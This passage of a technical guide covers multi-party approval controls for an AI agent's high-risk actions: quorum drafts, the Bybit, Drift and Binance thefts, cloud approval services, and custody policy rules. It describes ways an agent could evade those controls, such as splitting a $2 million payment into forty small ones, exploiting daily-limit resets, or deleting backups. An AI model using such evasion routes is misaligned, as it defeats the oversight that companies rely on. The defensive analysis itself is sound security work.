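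All this assumes that the intruder doesn't control the software that compares the hashes. Schrock divides deployments into three classes. In the strongest, the system that carries out the action, such as a bank's payment system, verifies the approvals itself. In the second, software between the agent and the credential verifies them, and anyone who controls that software can bypass the check. In the weakest, the system only keeps records for auditors. The company's gate belongs to the second class, because its bank accepts an ordinary signature and never receives the approval records.

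### The ten checks in the quorum draft

Schrock's documents are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one. In a companion draft, Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, sets out ten conditions that a group of approvals must meet:

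1. The policy states a recognised approval mode, a threshold of at least one and a list of eligible approvers.
2. Every signature is valid, and each device checked its owner's PIN or biometric before signing.
3. Every record contains the hash of the action that is about to run.
4. Every approver is on the list in the role they signed under.
5. The approvers are different people, and none of them made the request.
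6. The approvers' keys are all different.
7. The number of approvals meets the threshold.
8. If the policy sets an order, the approvals follow it and their recorded times increase.
9. If the policy requires a chain, each approval is linked to the completed one before it.
10. The recorded times fall within a set window, which is 15 minutes by default.

The sixth condition catches a single device registered under two names, which would pass a check that compared only names. Under the second condition, one bad signature invalidates the whole group, even if three others are valid. This keeps the money safe, but a faulty device could block a payment, so the software that collects approvals must test each one before adding it. The payment software then repeats all ten checks, because an attacker may control the collecting software.

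The payment software must also obtain the policy and the list of approvers from a source it trusts. If it accepted the policy that arrived with the approvals, an attacker could supply a policy that requires only one approval.

The default window is too short for the company, whose third approver in the earlier example answered 55 minutes after the first.

Approvers sign refusals too, so nobody can later mistake a refusal for a missing response. Schrock treats one person's refusal as evidence for the company to weigh, so the company needs its own rule on whether a payment can go ahead when three people approve and a fourth refuses.

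### Putting approvals in order

Some decisions depend on earlier ones. For example, the finance director may want to approve the $2 million payment only after the warehouse manager has confirmed the delivery. Timestamps are weak evidence of this order because whoever prepares the records can falsify them.

In earlier versions of the quorum draft, each new record included a hash of the previous approver's record, which was meant to prove the order in which approvers signed. Schrock withdrew the claim that this proves the order in September 2026. Software can prepare all the records before anyone signs, so the approvers could sign in reverse order and the chain would still look correct.

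The replacement hashes the previous approver's completed approval, including the signature. The finance director's record now contains a value that nobody can compute until the warehouse manager has signed. If the manager signs again, the value changes and the director must also sign again. The chain proves that the director's device signed data that depended on the manager's signature, but not that the director saw the manager's approval or when either signed.

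Ordering also makes a quorum harder to reach. Under an ordered 3-of-5 rule, the first three people on the list must all approve. If each person is reachable 90% of the time, the chance of reaching those three is 0.9³, or 72.9%, compared with 99.1% when any three will do. A company should probably use ordering only where a later approver relies on an earlier one's answer.

### What the drafts do not prove

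The ten checks can't stop approvers who collude, an attacker who coerces enough of them, or one person who has registered several identities. They do leave evidence of who signed, which may deter insiders. Schrock also warns against confusing a quorum of people with a threshold of key shares, since combining enough shares proves only that somebody had them.

A valid set of approvals also doesn't prove that the payment happened or that anyone understood it. Schrock describes the resulting receipt as evidence and leaves the decision to the system that receives it. An auditor can verify a receipt offline, but can't learn from it whether someone has since revoked an approver's key.

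The mathematical evidence is also limited. One formal model proves properties of the receipt process, but only for a fixed 2-of-2 quorum, and no formal proof covers the new chain. Three verifiers, written in JavaScript, Python and Go, agree on the published test cases, but they come from the same project and could share a misreading. An outside verifier written in Rust passed 164 cases in July 2026, before the latest changes.

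Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, which is behind the design. Both drafts are individual submissions, with no working group and no assigned path to publication in the RFC series, where internet standards appear. Each expires after six months unless its author renews it. Their security claims have narrowed within a few months, which reflects well on the author's candour but makes the drafts a poor basis for a long-term file format. The company can safely copy their list of fields and checks without promising auditors that its records follow a standard.

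### Recording what the person asked for

Each approval record covers one request, which may be the last step in a longer chain. For example, an employee may ask one agent to settle the month's invoices, that agent divides the work among others, and one of them proposes the $2 million payment. Each agent passes on its own reading of the task, so the final request may differ from what the employee wanted.

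The Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP) records this chain in a token that contains the employee's request and limits, followed by a signed entry for each agent that handled the task. Each signature covers all earlier entries, so altering one of them is detectable. *HDP* (Dalugoda, March 2026) proposes that agents verify the token before acting and reject it if it has expired, normally after 24 hours, or came from another session.

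By October, the purpose had changed. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) now describes HDP as "not an authorization protocol" and forbids services from using a token to allow or refuse an action. A second check alongside the system's access control would give attackers another target, and its refusals could look like faults. The token is now only a record for auditors, who can compare the original request with each agent's account of it.

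Several weaknesses make HDP unsuitable as an approval record:

- One key signs every entry, so a signature doesn't prove which agent wrote it.
- An agent that deletes the last entries leaves a shorter chain that still verifies, which could hide what its helpers did.
- When two people approve the same task, the second person's token contains a link to the first. A token that replaces an earlier one uses the same kind of link, so an auditor needs other records to tell joint approval from a changed request.

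Like Schrock's documents, HDP is an individual draft and not a standard. The company could use it to investigate how a bad payment request arose, but would still need signed approvals of the payment itself.

### Bybit: three valid signatures on the wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit prepared a routine transfer of ether, Ethereum's currency, from a cold wallet, which holds reserves, to a wallet for daily withdrawals. The cold wallet was a multisig contract built with Safe's software that needed three signatures. The signers opened Safe's website, saw the transfer they expected, and approved it on their hardware wallets, small devices that keep signing keys off the computer.

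Attackers had already used a Safe developer's compromised computer to alter the website's code. The altered code targeted Bybit's wallet, so other customers saw nothing unusual. For Bybit, the code displayed the expected transfer but sent a different transaction to the hardware wallets.

The main difference was in a field called "operation". A 0 means an ordinary call, in which another contract runs its code on its own data. A 1 means a delegatecall, in which the wallet runs the other contract's code on the wallet's data, and that code can then change anything the wallet stores. The altered page replaced the 0 with a 1 and pointed the transaction at a contract the attackers had written.

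A Safe wallet stores the address of a separate logic contract, which contains the rules for checking signatures, and runs that contract's code whenever someone uses the wallet. The attackers' contract had a function named "transfer" that replaced the stored address with that of another contract they controlled, and moved no money. The wallet then followed the attackers' rules, and they emptied it of about $1.5 billion in ether and related tokens without any more signatures from Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

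The hardware wallets displayed hashes and raw transaction data, but didn't show that the wallet's logic was about to change. The signers were therefore blind signing, approving a request whose real content they couldn't read. The signatures were genuine, came from the right people and matched the transaction exactly. The action hash would have passed every check, because the attackers made their change before anyone signed.

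### Drift: signatures that waited for the attackers

Drift Protocol, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, let any two of five people use its administrator powers. Solana transactions normally expire about a minute after they are created. Solana also offers durable nonces for people who need longer to collect signatures. These replace the usual time marker with a stored number, and a signed transaction stays valid until someone uses or changes that number, which may be weeks later or never.

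According to Drift, the attackers had prepared transactions of this kind by 23 March 2026 and obtained signatures from two of the five members, apparently by misleading them about what they were signing. On 27 March, Drift replaced a member and moved the powers to a new group. By 30 March, the attackers again had what they needed from two members.

They submitted two signed transactions seconds apart on 1 April. The first proposed giving the attackers control and recorded the first member's approval. The second added the second approval and carried out the proposal. Drift required no delay between approval and execution, so nobody had time to cancel the proposal. The attackers then used the administrator powers to make a worthless token count as collateral, raised the withdrawal limits and took real assets. Estimates of the loss range from about $280 million to $285 million.

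The low threshold helped the attackers. If an attacker has a 2% chance of controlling each member, as in the earlier calculation, a 2-of-5 rule fails about 0.38% of the time, almost 50 times as often as a 3-of-5 rule. But requiring a third signature might not have stopped attackers who had weeks to deceive the signers. Each signature also remained usable while they deceived the next signer, and nothing on the blockchain showed the group that a proposal was waiting.

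### Making the request readable

Ethereum has a format for readable signing, EIP-712, which lets a device show named fields instead of a single hash. Safe's transactions already use it, but in the transaction Bybit's signers approved, the most important field was a single digit and the details of the call were raw bytes. To warn the signers, their devices would have needed to decode the call and display something like "replace this wallet's logic contract". They would also have needed a trustworthy description of the contract, because a device that relied on the function's name would have displayed "transfer".

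For company payments, Schrock requires the approver's device to build the display from the same data it hashes, never from a separate description. For high-value actions, the policy hash should also cover the template that turns the data into text, so that nobody can change the wording unnoticed. The largest payments need a second display that the operator of the approval service doesn't control. The company's payment software could send the amount and account number to each approver's phone from the copy of the request that it will execute, so a false page elsewhere couldn't alter both displays.

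Schrock's optional display hash also records the text that the device was supposed to show. It can't prove what appeared on the screen, since malware on the device could alter it, or that the person read it. Even an accurate display may not reveal an effect that isn't in the request, such as a flaw in a new software release.

### Checking on a separate device

A second computer can calculate the expected hash from the intended transfer, and the signer can compare it with the hash on the hardware wallet. At Bybit, the two hashes would have differed. The second computer must get the transfer's details from somewhere other than the suspect website, or it will calculate the hash of the attackers' version.

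The comparison must also cover the whole hash. People tend to check only the first and last four characters, and eight hexadecimal characters have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. An attacker who can vary an unimportant part of the transaction could try that many variations on one graphics card to find a match. Software that compares the two complete hashes is more reliable than tired people, if it runs on the separate device.

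### Simulation before signing

A simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the current system and lists the changes it would make. A simulation of the Bybit transaction would have shown a new logic address and no transfer to the withdrawal wallet. A dry run of a vault deletion could list every backup it would delete.

Conditions can change between simulation and execution, and a malicious contract can behave harmlessly until attackers activate it. Signers should therefore simulate the transaction again just before execution and refuse it if it calls code they don't recognise. Simulation is less useful for a bank payment, because it can confirm that the account exists but not that it belongs to the supplier.

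### Expiry and cancellation

If Drift's signatures had expired after 15 minutes, the attackers would have needed both members to sign within that period. An expiry time works only if the signed data contains it and the enforcement point checks it against its own clock. Expiry would not have helped Bybit, whose attackers were ready to use the signatures immediately.

A change of membership should also cancel every outstanding approval. Drift couldn't easily have cancelled these one by one, because a signature that someone keeps privately leaves no trace until they use it. Schrock's design cancels them automatically. Each record contains the hash of the policy, and the payment software compares it with the current policy's hash before acting. Removing an approver changes the hash, so every earlier approval fails. Legitimate requests in progress fail too, and their approvers have to sign again.

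Automatic cancellation doesn't protect a new group from the deception that worked on the old one. At Drift, the attackers again got what they needed from two members within three days of the change.

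## Setting up multi-party approval in AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

The company may not have to write its own gate for every action, because the large cloud platforms have built-in approval services. AWS holds one operation until enough people agree to it. Approval in Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure mostly gives the requester a temporary role, a set of permissions they can use repeatedly until the role expires. Like a CloudHSM quorum token, this kind of approval can cover more than the approver had in mind.

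### Creating an approval team in AWS

The administrator first creates an identity source in the management account, which controls the company's other AWS accounts. The identity source connects Multi-party approval to IAM Identity Center, the AWS service through which approvers log in. AWS allows only one identity source. AWS's *Set up Multi-party approval* strongly recommends using an outside login provider to manage the approvers' identities. Otherwise, the Identity Center administrator could change the approvers' passwords and vote as them. The company gains little from an outside provider if the same person administers both services.

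Next, the administrator chooses the approvers and the threshold. AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and a threshold of at least two, and recommends a threshold below the number of approvers. A team can have up to 20 approvers and an account up to ten teams, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval* (2025), a draft guide for AWS's separate European cloud. The company's 3-of-5 rule is within these limits. The team becomes active only if every approver accepts the invitation within 24 hours, so one unavailable approver can delay the setup.

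The administrator then shares the team with the accounts that need it. For backups, AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends managing the team in a second AWS organization, a separate group of accounts with its own management account, so that an attacker who takes over the main organization doesn't also control the approvers. The company shares the team with the account that owns the vault and the account it would use for recovery. An administrator of the vault's account then links the vault to the team.

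AWS stores every approval team in its Northern Virginia region, even if the vault is elsewhere. An outage there can delay approvals for resources in other regions.

### Voting, and changing the team

AWS currently lists seven protected operations. Four are in AWS Backup: opening recovery access to a vault, revoking that access, linking a vault to an approval team and unlinking it. The other three are in AWS Payment Cryptography, which manages keys for payment processing. They are linking an approval team, unlinking it, and importing a root certificate's public key, which determines whose keys the service will trust in later exchanges.

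Approvers vote on these requests in the 24-hour session described earlier. Since February 2026, they have also had to enter a six-digit code that AWS emails them when they submit a vote. They have ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. AWS (2026) says the code stops Identity Center administrators from resetting an approver's credentials and voting as that approver. In May, AWS (2026) announced the same check for votes on air-gapped vaults, with no setup required. The code goes to the email address registered in Identity Center, so it helps only if the administrator can't change that address or read the mailbox.

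Changing an active team also takes a vote. The administrator proposes new approvers, a new threshold or the team's deletion, and AWS applies the change only if the current team approves it. The process has several rules:

- The vote lasts up to 24 hours, and AWS accepts only one proposed update at a time.
- New approvers have another 24 hours to accept their invitations. The existing team keeps working in the meantime, and the update fails if anyone declines.
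- The administrator can cancel a proposed update or deletion while the team is still voting.
- An inactive team has no such protection, and the administrator can delete it without a vote.

One administrator therefore can't replace the approvers. But three of the company's five approvers could vote to lower the threshold to two or to replace the other two. The administrator could delete the company's Identity Center instance, but this would lock the approvers out and block protected operations.

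AWS counts an approver as inactive after they miss two sessions. If too few active approvers remain to meet the threshold, the team can't approve anything, including changes to fix the team itself, and the company has to use a separate recovery process. AWS therefore recommends checking the team's health regularly. The company should also keep the records in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, because the approval portal shows past decisions for only a month.

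### Deleting the backup vault on AWS

None of this would stop the agent from deleting the production vault, because the AWS Backup integration governs access for recovery. If an attacker took over the company's AWS account, copies in a logically air-gapped vault, which has extra isolation, would survive, but the company might be unable to reach them. As AWS describes the process, someone at the company requests access from a clean account, the approval team votes, and AWS shares the vault with that account. The clean account gets a restore access vault, which shows the original backups but holds no data that anyone could change or delete.

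If the agent's credentials permit deletion, AWS deletes the production vault's backups without asking the team or telling it. The company has to build the hold itself:

1. Remove the permissions to delete backups and vaults from the agent's role.
2. Add a service control policy, a rule that limits what the accounts in an organization can do. It should deny these deletions to everyone except one role.
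3. Give that role only to the company's own approval gate, which checks for three signatures on the exact request before it deletes anything.
4. Lock the vault with a minimum retention period, so that nobody can delete a backup or shorten its retention early.

A service control policy doesn't restrict the management account, so the vault and the agent should both be in other accounts. The lock also has to be in compliance mode, because users with enough permissions can remove a lock in governance mode.

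The retention lock also protects against mistaken or deceived approvers. If the minimum is 35 days, a backup made today will last 35 days even if all five approvers agree to delete it. AWS won't delete a vault until it is empty, so the vault lasts at least as long. The disadvantage is that the company has to pay for storage until the last backup's retention period ends, even if the vault is redundant.

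### Temporary roles in Google Cloud

Google Cloud's approval service is Privileged Access Manager. An administrator creates an entitlement, which sets out who may request a role, how long they may hold it and who must approve. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* explains that the service adds the role when the request succeeds and removes it when the time is up. A request expires if nobody approves or denies it within 24 hours.

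According to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*, an entitlement can require up to five approvals from a list of up to 20 people or groups. A second level of approvers, with the same limits, is in preview for customers on the higher tiers of Google's security product. A single refusal at either level rejects the request, which is stricter than the company's 3-of-5 rule.

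Two configuration mistakes are easy to make. A group can have fewer members than the number of approvals required, in which case its requests can never succeed. The same person can also be listed at both approval levels, as in Google's sample configuration, so a company that wants separate reviewers should check that its two lists don't overlap. Separately, an administrator can let requesters activate a role without any approval.

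Agents can request roles under their own identities. A preview feature also lets them approve requests if an administrator allows it, and Google suggests using them to check requests against support tickets. The company should leave agent approval off, under its rule that an AI system's approval never counts towards the threshold. It should also check the setting in each project (Google's container for related resources), because a project can override the setting it inherits, as Google Cloud's *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings* shows.

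### Deleting the backup vault on Google Cloud

If the company's vault were on Google Cloud, its main protection would be the minimum retention period that Google Cloud enforces on backup vaults. Nobody can change or delete a backup until that period ends.

The agent could instead try to delete the whole project that contains the vault. To prevent this, Google Cloud automatically places a lien, a block on deletion, on projects that hold these backups. A user with the old Owner role can remove the lien, so Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* shows how to put its removal behind an approval:

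1. Take the Owner role, and the role that modifies liens, away from everyone who shouldn't have permanent power to remove liens.
2. Create a custom role whose only permission is to change liens.
3. Create an entitlement for that role, with a maximum duration such as one hour and a required justification.
4. Set the number of approvals. The tutorial suggests one or more, and the company would choose three.

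After three approvals, the agent could remove the lien itself. The approval covers the role, not just one lien, and Google recommends setting up the entitlement for a whole folder of projects. The agent might therefore be able to remove liens from other projects in the folder during that hour. The company can avoid this by limiting the entitlement to one project. The lien also doesn't return when the role expires, so anyone who already has permission to delete the project could do so the next day without further approval.

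The entitlement for liens doesn't control deletion of the vault itself after the retention period. To control that, the company could create another custom role with only the permission to delete vaults, and require three approvals for it too.

Privileged Access Manager restrains the agent more than it restrains administrators. Creating an entitlement requires permission to change the project's access policy, and an administrator with that permission can probably give themselves the role directly. Administrators can also delete the entitlement. The agent should not have permission to do any of this.

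### Administrative settings in Google Workspace

Google Workspace, Google's email and document service, has a separate approval feature for administrators, *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions*. It covers settings such as two-step verification, account recovery and login through another provider, but not backup vaults. The "Vault" operation on its list is an export from Google Vault, a tool for keeping and searching company messages.

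When one administrator tries to change a protected setting, another has to approve it. The approver sees both the current setting and the proposed one. If the approver agrees, Google makes the change. An unanswered request expires after three days.

The feature still helps protect the vault, because it can protect the people who approve requests to delete it. One protected setting is domain-wide delegation, which lets an application act as any user in the company. An agent with that access might read the approvers' email and collect their one-time codes.

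However, the feature is off by default and needs at least two super administrators, the accounts with full control, according to Google Workspace (2025). One super administrator can switch it off, apparently without anyone else's agreement. Changes made through an API have separate approval settings, which cover fewer operations than the console settings do. Since an agent is more likely to use the API, the company should turn on those settings too.

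### Resource Guard in Azure

Azure is the only one of these platforms with a ready-made approval for deleting backups. The feature, called multi-user authorization, uses a Resource Guard, which is a separate object linked to the vault. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes two people with different roles, a backup administrator who manages the vault and a security administrator who owns the guard. A protected operation succeeds only if the person or program requesting it has permission on both the vault and the guard.

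For the main type of vault, Microsoft lists eight protected operations. Two are always protected: removing the guard's protection and turning off soft delete, which keeps deleted backups recoverable for a time. The other six, which include deleting backup data, disabling immutability and shortening the retention period, are protected by default but can be exempted. The company should keep all six protected, because an exemption applies to every vault linked to the guard.

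The guard protects the vault better when the two are more separate. The guard can be in the same subscription as the vault (a subscription is Azure's unit for billing and access), in a different subscription, or in a different tenant, which has its own directory of users. Microsoft says that if the guard is in a different tenant, an attacker with stolen credentials from the vault's tenant can't perform protected operations unless a security administrator in the guard's tenant approves.

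Microsoft's *Configure Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard in Azure Backup* recommends handling approvals with Privileged Identity Management, Azure's service for temporary roles. The agent's request would go as follows:

1. The agent asks Azure to stop protecting the production database and delete its backups. Azure refuses, because the agent has no role on the guard.
2. The backup administrator requests the Backup MUA Operator role on the guard, which permits the protected operations.
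3. An approver reviews the request and approves it.
4. The backup administrator deletes the backups, and then the vault.
5. The role expires after a set period.

This separates the duties well but doesn't reproduce the 3-of-5 rule. The first approver to respond decides the request, according to Microsoft's *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*, which covers the version of Azure sold in China. Adding approvers therefore doesn't raise the threshold above one. To require three, the company could collect the signatures in its own gate and have the gate approve the request through Microsoft's API. The gate's login could then approve requests just as an approver's can, so it would need the same protection.

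The approvers must answer within 24 hours, the same limit as in Microsoft's global service. If the security administrator does not name any approvers, Azure approves every request automatically, so a company could have a guard, a role and a request process in place and still have no second person reviewing requests.

Someone given the role to delete one set of backups can also remove the guard's protection from the vault, because both operations require the same role. The company should therefore grant the role only for a short time and check the vault's settings afterwards. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* gives the permitted duration as one to 24 hours. The security administrator should never grant the broader Contributor role for this purpose, since its holder could delete the guard.

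Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* says a blocked attempt creates a request for the guard's owner to approve, but Microsoft's detailed setup guide says the attempt fails and the administrator asks for the role separately. The company should try this on a test vault to see which happens.

### Comparing the services

| | AWS Multi-party approval | Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager | Google Workspace | Azure Resource Guard with Privileged Identity Management |
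|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can protect | Seven operations in AWS Backup and Payment Cryptography | Temporary use of most roles | Listed administrative settings | Eight backup operations on the main type of vault |
| Largest team | 20 people | 20 people or groups per level | Any administrators with the right to review | Chosen users or groups |
| Minimum threshold | Two | One, or none if the administrator doesn't require approval | One | One, or none if nobody names an approver |
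| Time limits | 24 hours to vote | 24 hours to approve; the role's maximum duration can be 30 minutes to seven days | Three days to approve | 24 hours to approve; the role lasts up to 24 hours |
| Can an administrator remove it? | Not alone, while the team is active | Yes | Yes, a super administrator can | The vault's administrator can't without the guard role; the guard's owner can |
| Can a service account request? | Yes | Yes | Through some APIs | Probably only with a person's help, because activating a role can involve a login check |
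| Can a service account approve? | No, approvers are Identity Center users | Yes, if an administrator allows it | No, approvers are administrators | Not under its own name, but software can use an approver's login |
| Does it hold the vault deletion? | No | Only if the company puts the delete permission behind an entitlement | No | Yes, for deletion of the backups, with one approver |

Multi-party approval for the vault takes the least work to set up in Azure and the most in AWS. AWS has the strongest protection for its approval team, but the team can't vote on the request the company is worried about. A retention lock is also worth having on any of these platforms, because it doesn't depend on the approvers' judgement.

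### Actions and credentials outside the services

These services don't let customers require approval for arbitrary API calls. AWS customers can't add their own operations to the list that multi-party approval covers, so the agent's $2 million payment and its software release would both go ahead without approval. Google Cloud and Azure can require approval for a role that allows software releases, but the agent could then install any release while it held the role. None of these platforms controls a supplier payment made through a bank, unless the company keeps the bank credential in a cloud service and requires a role to access it.

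The services also leave the judgement to the approvers, who often see little more than the requester's justification. Azure can require a support ticket number, but it doesn't check whether the ticket exists or matches the request. None of the services tests whether another copy of the database can be restored.

A credential that reaches the data by another route bypasses the approval. Resource Guard protects the copies in the vault but not the live database, so an agent with permission to delete the database could do so without any role on the guard. On Google Cloud, anyone who still holds a forgotten Owner role can remove a lien. Approval also does little to control how someone uses a role afterwards. An Azure user can activate a role on a secure company laptop and then use it from a different device, unless the company sets a separate rule against it.

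Microsoft recommends testing the setup after enabling the guard. On every platform, the company can run its usual bypass test by using the agent's credentials to try to delete a test backup, shorten its retention and remove its protection. AWS should block these attempts because of the service control policy, Google Cloud because of missing permissions or the retention period, and Azure because the agent has no role on the guard. If an attempt succeeds, or fails for some other reason, the control isn't working as intended.

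## Approval rules on top of shared keys in digital asset custody

Custody systems for digital assets control payments to outside parties, which the cloud services mostly do not control. A custodian holds cryptocurrency or other tokens for its customers, often with each signing key split into shares so that no one machine can sign alone. Splitting the key does not check whether a payment is sensible, so custodians put a policy engine in front of the shares to check each payment and determine whose approval it needs.

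Suppose the supplier asks for its $2 million in a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for one dollar. The company keeps its stablecoins with a custodian. The agent can request a transfer but has no share of the key.

### From request to broadcast

IPTF, the Ethereum Foundation's Institutional Privacy Task Force, has published a pattern for this kind of custody. Under it, the payment would go through six steps:

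1. The agent submits a request to the custodian's API with the token, the amount and the supplier's address on the blockchain.
2. The policy engine checks the request against the list of permitted destinations, the limits and the approvals that the rules require.
3. If people have to approve, the engine notifies them and waits.
4. The engine releases the request to the signing nodes, which are the machines that hold the key shares.
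5. The nodes jointly produce a threshold signature.
6. Coordinating software broadcasts the signed transaction to the blockchain.

A log records the approvals, the refusals and the nodes that signed.

This system has one threshold for the people who approve a transaction and another for the nodes that sign it. In IPTF's example, a bank moves tokenised bonds under a 2-of-3 policy that covers its compliance, operations and treasury departments. Operations makes the request, compliance approves it on a dashboard, and two nodes sign it once the policy engine releases it. An attacker who takes over the engine could therefore get a valid signature without any approver, and splitting the key into more shares wouldn't help. IPTF lists a compromised or misconfigured engine among the risks and advises adding offline approvals for high-value payments.

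The company could also look for a custodian whose nodes check the approvals themselves. Each node would store the approvers' public keys and sign only after receiving three valid signatures on the exact payment. An attacker would then have to take over enough nodes to produce a signature, as well as the engine.

The custodian can also refuse to sign, which would freeze the company's money. IPTF recommends having a way to withdraw the money without the custodian, such as a transaction signed in advance. Anyone who obtains that transaction may be able to use it, as happened at Drift, so it should send the money only to an address that the company controls.

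### Rules for the $2 million payment

The company might give its custodian these rules:

| Subject | Rule | Effect on the $2 million payment |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request | Allow plain transfers of listed tokens and refuse everything else, including changes to the wallet itself | Passes |
| Destination | Pay only listed addresses; adding one takes three of five approvers and 24 hours | Waits until the supplier's address is on the list |
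| Role | The agent can make requests but can't approve them or edit the rules | Passes |
| Amount | Above $100,000, require three of five approvers, including one from outside the company | Needs three approvals |
| Running totals | Without approval, release at most $200,000 in 24 hours and $500,000 in 30 days | Doesn't apply, because people approve the payment |
| Ceiling | Even with approval, release at most $5 million in 30 days | Passes if earlier approved payments come to $3 million or less |
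| Time | Sign only on working days from 8:00 to 18:00, and within five minutes of the last approval | If the third approval arrives at 18:10, the approvers start again the next day |

The destination rule probably prevents the most fraud, because it would hold a payment to the account number on an altered invoice. It works only if the approvers confirm the address with the supplier. They could also send one dollar first and ask whether it arrived. Once an address is on the list, payments to it get less scrutiny, so an attacker who gets an address listed can collect small sums for months.

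The order of the rules can also matter, because some policy engines apply the first rule that matches a request and ignore the rest. If the company put "allow transfers under $100,000" at the top, the engine would never reach the destination rule for small payments. After every change, the company should test each rule with requests it ought to refuse.

### Forty payments of $50,000

Without the running totals, the agent could avoid every approval by splitting the $2 million into forty payments of $50,000, each under the $100,000 threshold. A policy engine that checks each payment separately, like the Open Agent Passport, would release them all.

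To repair this, the engine has to remember what it has already released. Under the rules above, it releases a payment of *a* dollars without approval only if

a ≤ 100,000, a + S₁ ≤ 200,000 and a + S₃₀ ≤ 500,000,

where S₁ is the total it released without approval in the past 24 hours and S₃₀ is the total for the past 30 days. The forty payments would then fare as follows:

| Limits in force | What happens to forty payments of $50,000 |
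|---|---|
| $100,000 per payment | All forty go out at once |
| Also $200,000 in 24 hours | Four go out each day, so all forty take ten days |
| Also $500,000 in 30 days | Ten go out by the third day, and the eleventh needs three approvers |

A daily limit by itself only slows the agent down. The monthly limit caps the loss at $500,000, a quarter of the original sum, and the held payment gives the approvers a reason to review the ten payments before it.

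An agent or attacker can get around a daily limit if the engine calculates the running total carelessly. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can send $200,000 at 23:59 and another $200,000 two minutes later, so the engine should add up payments over the previous 24 hours. If forty requests arrive in the same second and the engine reads the total before it has recorded any of them, it checks all forty against a total of zero. The engine has to check the total and add the new payment to it in a single step.

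The total should also cover everything that leaves the account. If the company ran ten agents and gave each its own monthly limit of $500,000, together they could send $5 million a month. Separate limits for each token or blockchain add up in the same way.

The right limit depends on normal spending. If the company usually pays $450,000 a month in small invoices, a $500,000 limit leaves little room for theft but will send some ordinary payments to the approvers in a busy month. An attacker could also use up the limit on purpose, so that every small invoice needs approval from three people. The extra requests would be a nuisance, and tired approvers are easier to fool, but this is better than losing $2 million.

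### How attackers reached Binance's signing service

These rules apply only to requests that go through the policy engine. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, by bypassing its normal withdrawal process. The money came from hot wallets, which stay online to pay customers' withdrawals. According to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026), Binance's wallets used MPC. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that a private key had leaked.

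That statement suggested one compromised laptop as the way in. The preliminary report of 3 November describes a campaign that lasted for months:

- **June:** An engineer who ran Binance's wallet systems searched online for an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who his colleagues were.
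- **September:** Attackers posing as recruiters approached a second engineer through a genuine job site. After two video interviews, one of them with the "chief executive" of an invented company, he downloaded a coding assignment onto his work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software didn't recognise.
- **20 October:** From that computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two engineers on the wallet team. On one of them they found a token that allowed its holder to deploy containers, which are packages that run a program on the company's servers.
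- **29 October:** They used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run a script, which gave them access to the service that signs transactions.

Mynavi News points out that Binance has not explained what the AI tool does or which of its functions the attackers abused. It may have been an agent that followed malicious instructions, or an ordinary program with too much access. In either case, the tool gave someone on one engineer's computer a way to reach two others. A company with internal agents can check for the same route by listing which machines each agent can change and who can give it instructions.

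The deployment token mattered more than the AI tool because whoever held it could run a program close enough to the signing service to send it requests. The token was not a signing key, and its owner would not have been on a list of people who can approve payments. The company should treat permission to deploy software there as permission to pay, and require the same three approvals.

This account of the break-in comes from Binance alone, but blockchain records support its last step. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* traced the money across ten blockchains and found evidence of a compromised signing system. According to Crypto Valley Journal, the attackers drained wallets on nine of the ten with ordinary signed transfers, and a second Ethereum wallet with its own key paid them directly. A trick that worked on one wallet's key would not explain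 all of these transfers.

The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit, but North Korea denies it. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance planned independent reviews of the incident. The Block's *Binance*, published at the end of November, covers the financial effects but adds nothing about the cause.

### Twenty minutes, and the four hours after

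Most of the money left in about 20 minutes. The times below are in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | Five wallets send 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million |
| Just after 20:10 | A Solana wallet sends tokens worth about $96 million |
| 20:20 | The Bitcoin wallet sends 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.47 billion |
| 20:24 | One transaction takes about $2.5 billion from an Ethereum wallet |
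| About 23:05 | A second wave takes smaller sums on Avalanche and Polygon |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer goes through |
| 00:10 | Binance removes the attackers' access to the Ethereum wallet |

Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування* places Binance's first internal alert at about the time of the bitcoin transfer, so staff had only a few minutes before the largest transfer. If the signing nodes had enforced a limit on the running total, they could have refused that transfer before anyone read an alert.

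For the Ethereum wallet, known as Binance 14, the attackers used EIP-7702, a feature Ethereum introduced in May 2025. It lets the owner of an ordinary wallet sign an authorisation that names a smart contract, and the wallet can then run that contract's code as its own. The attackers had written a short contract that emptied any wallet that authorised it, and had tested it on another wallet about four hours earlier.

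The authorisation contains the blockchain's identifier, the contract's address and the wallet's nonce, a counter that goes up with each transaction, unlike the random nonces in threshold signing. It has no amount or recipient, so a rule that checks only amounts would treat it as a request to move nothing. The company's first rule therefore refuses every request except a plain transfer. Bybit's signers approved a similar request that moved no money but changed who controlled the wallet.

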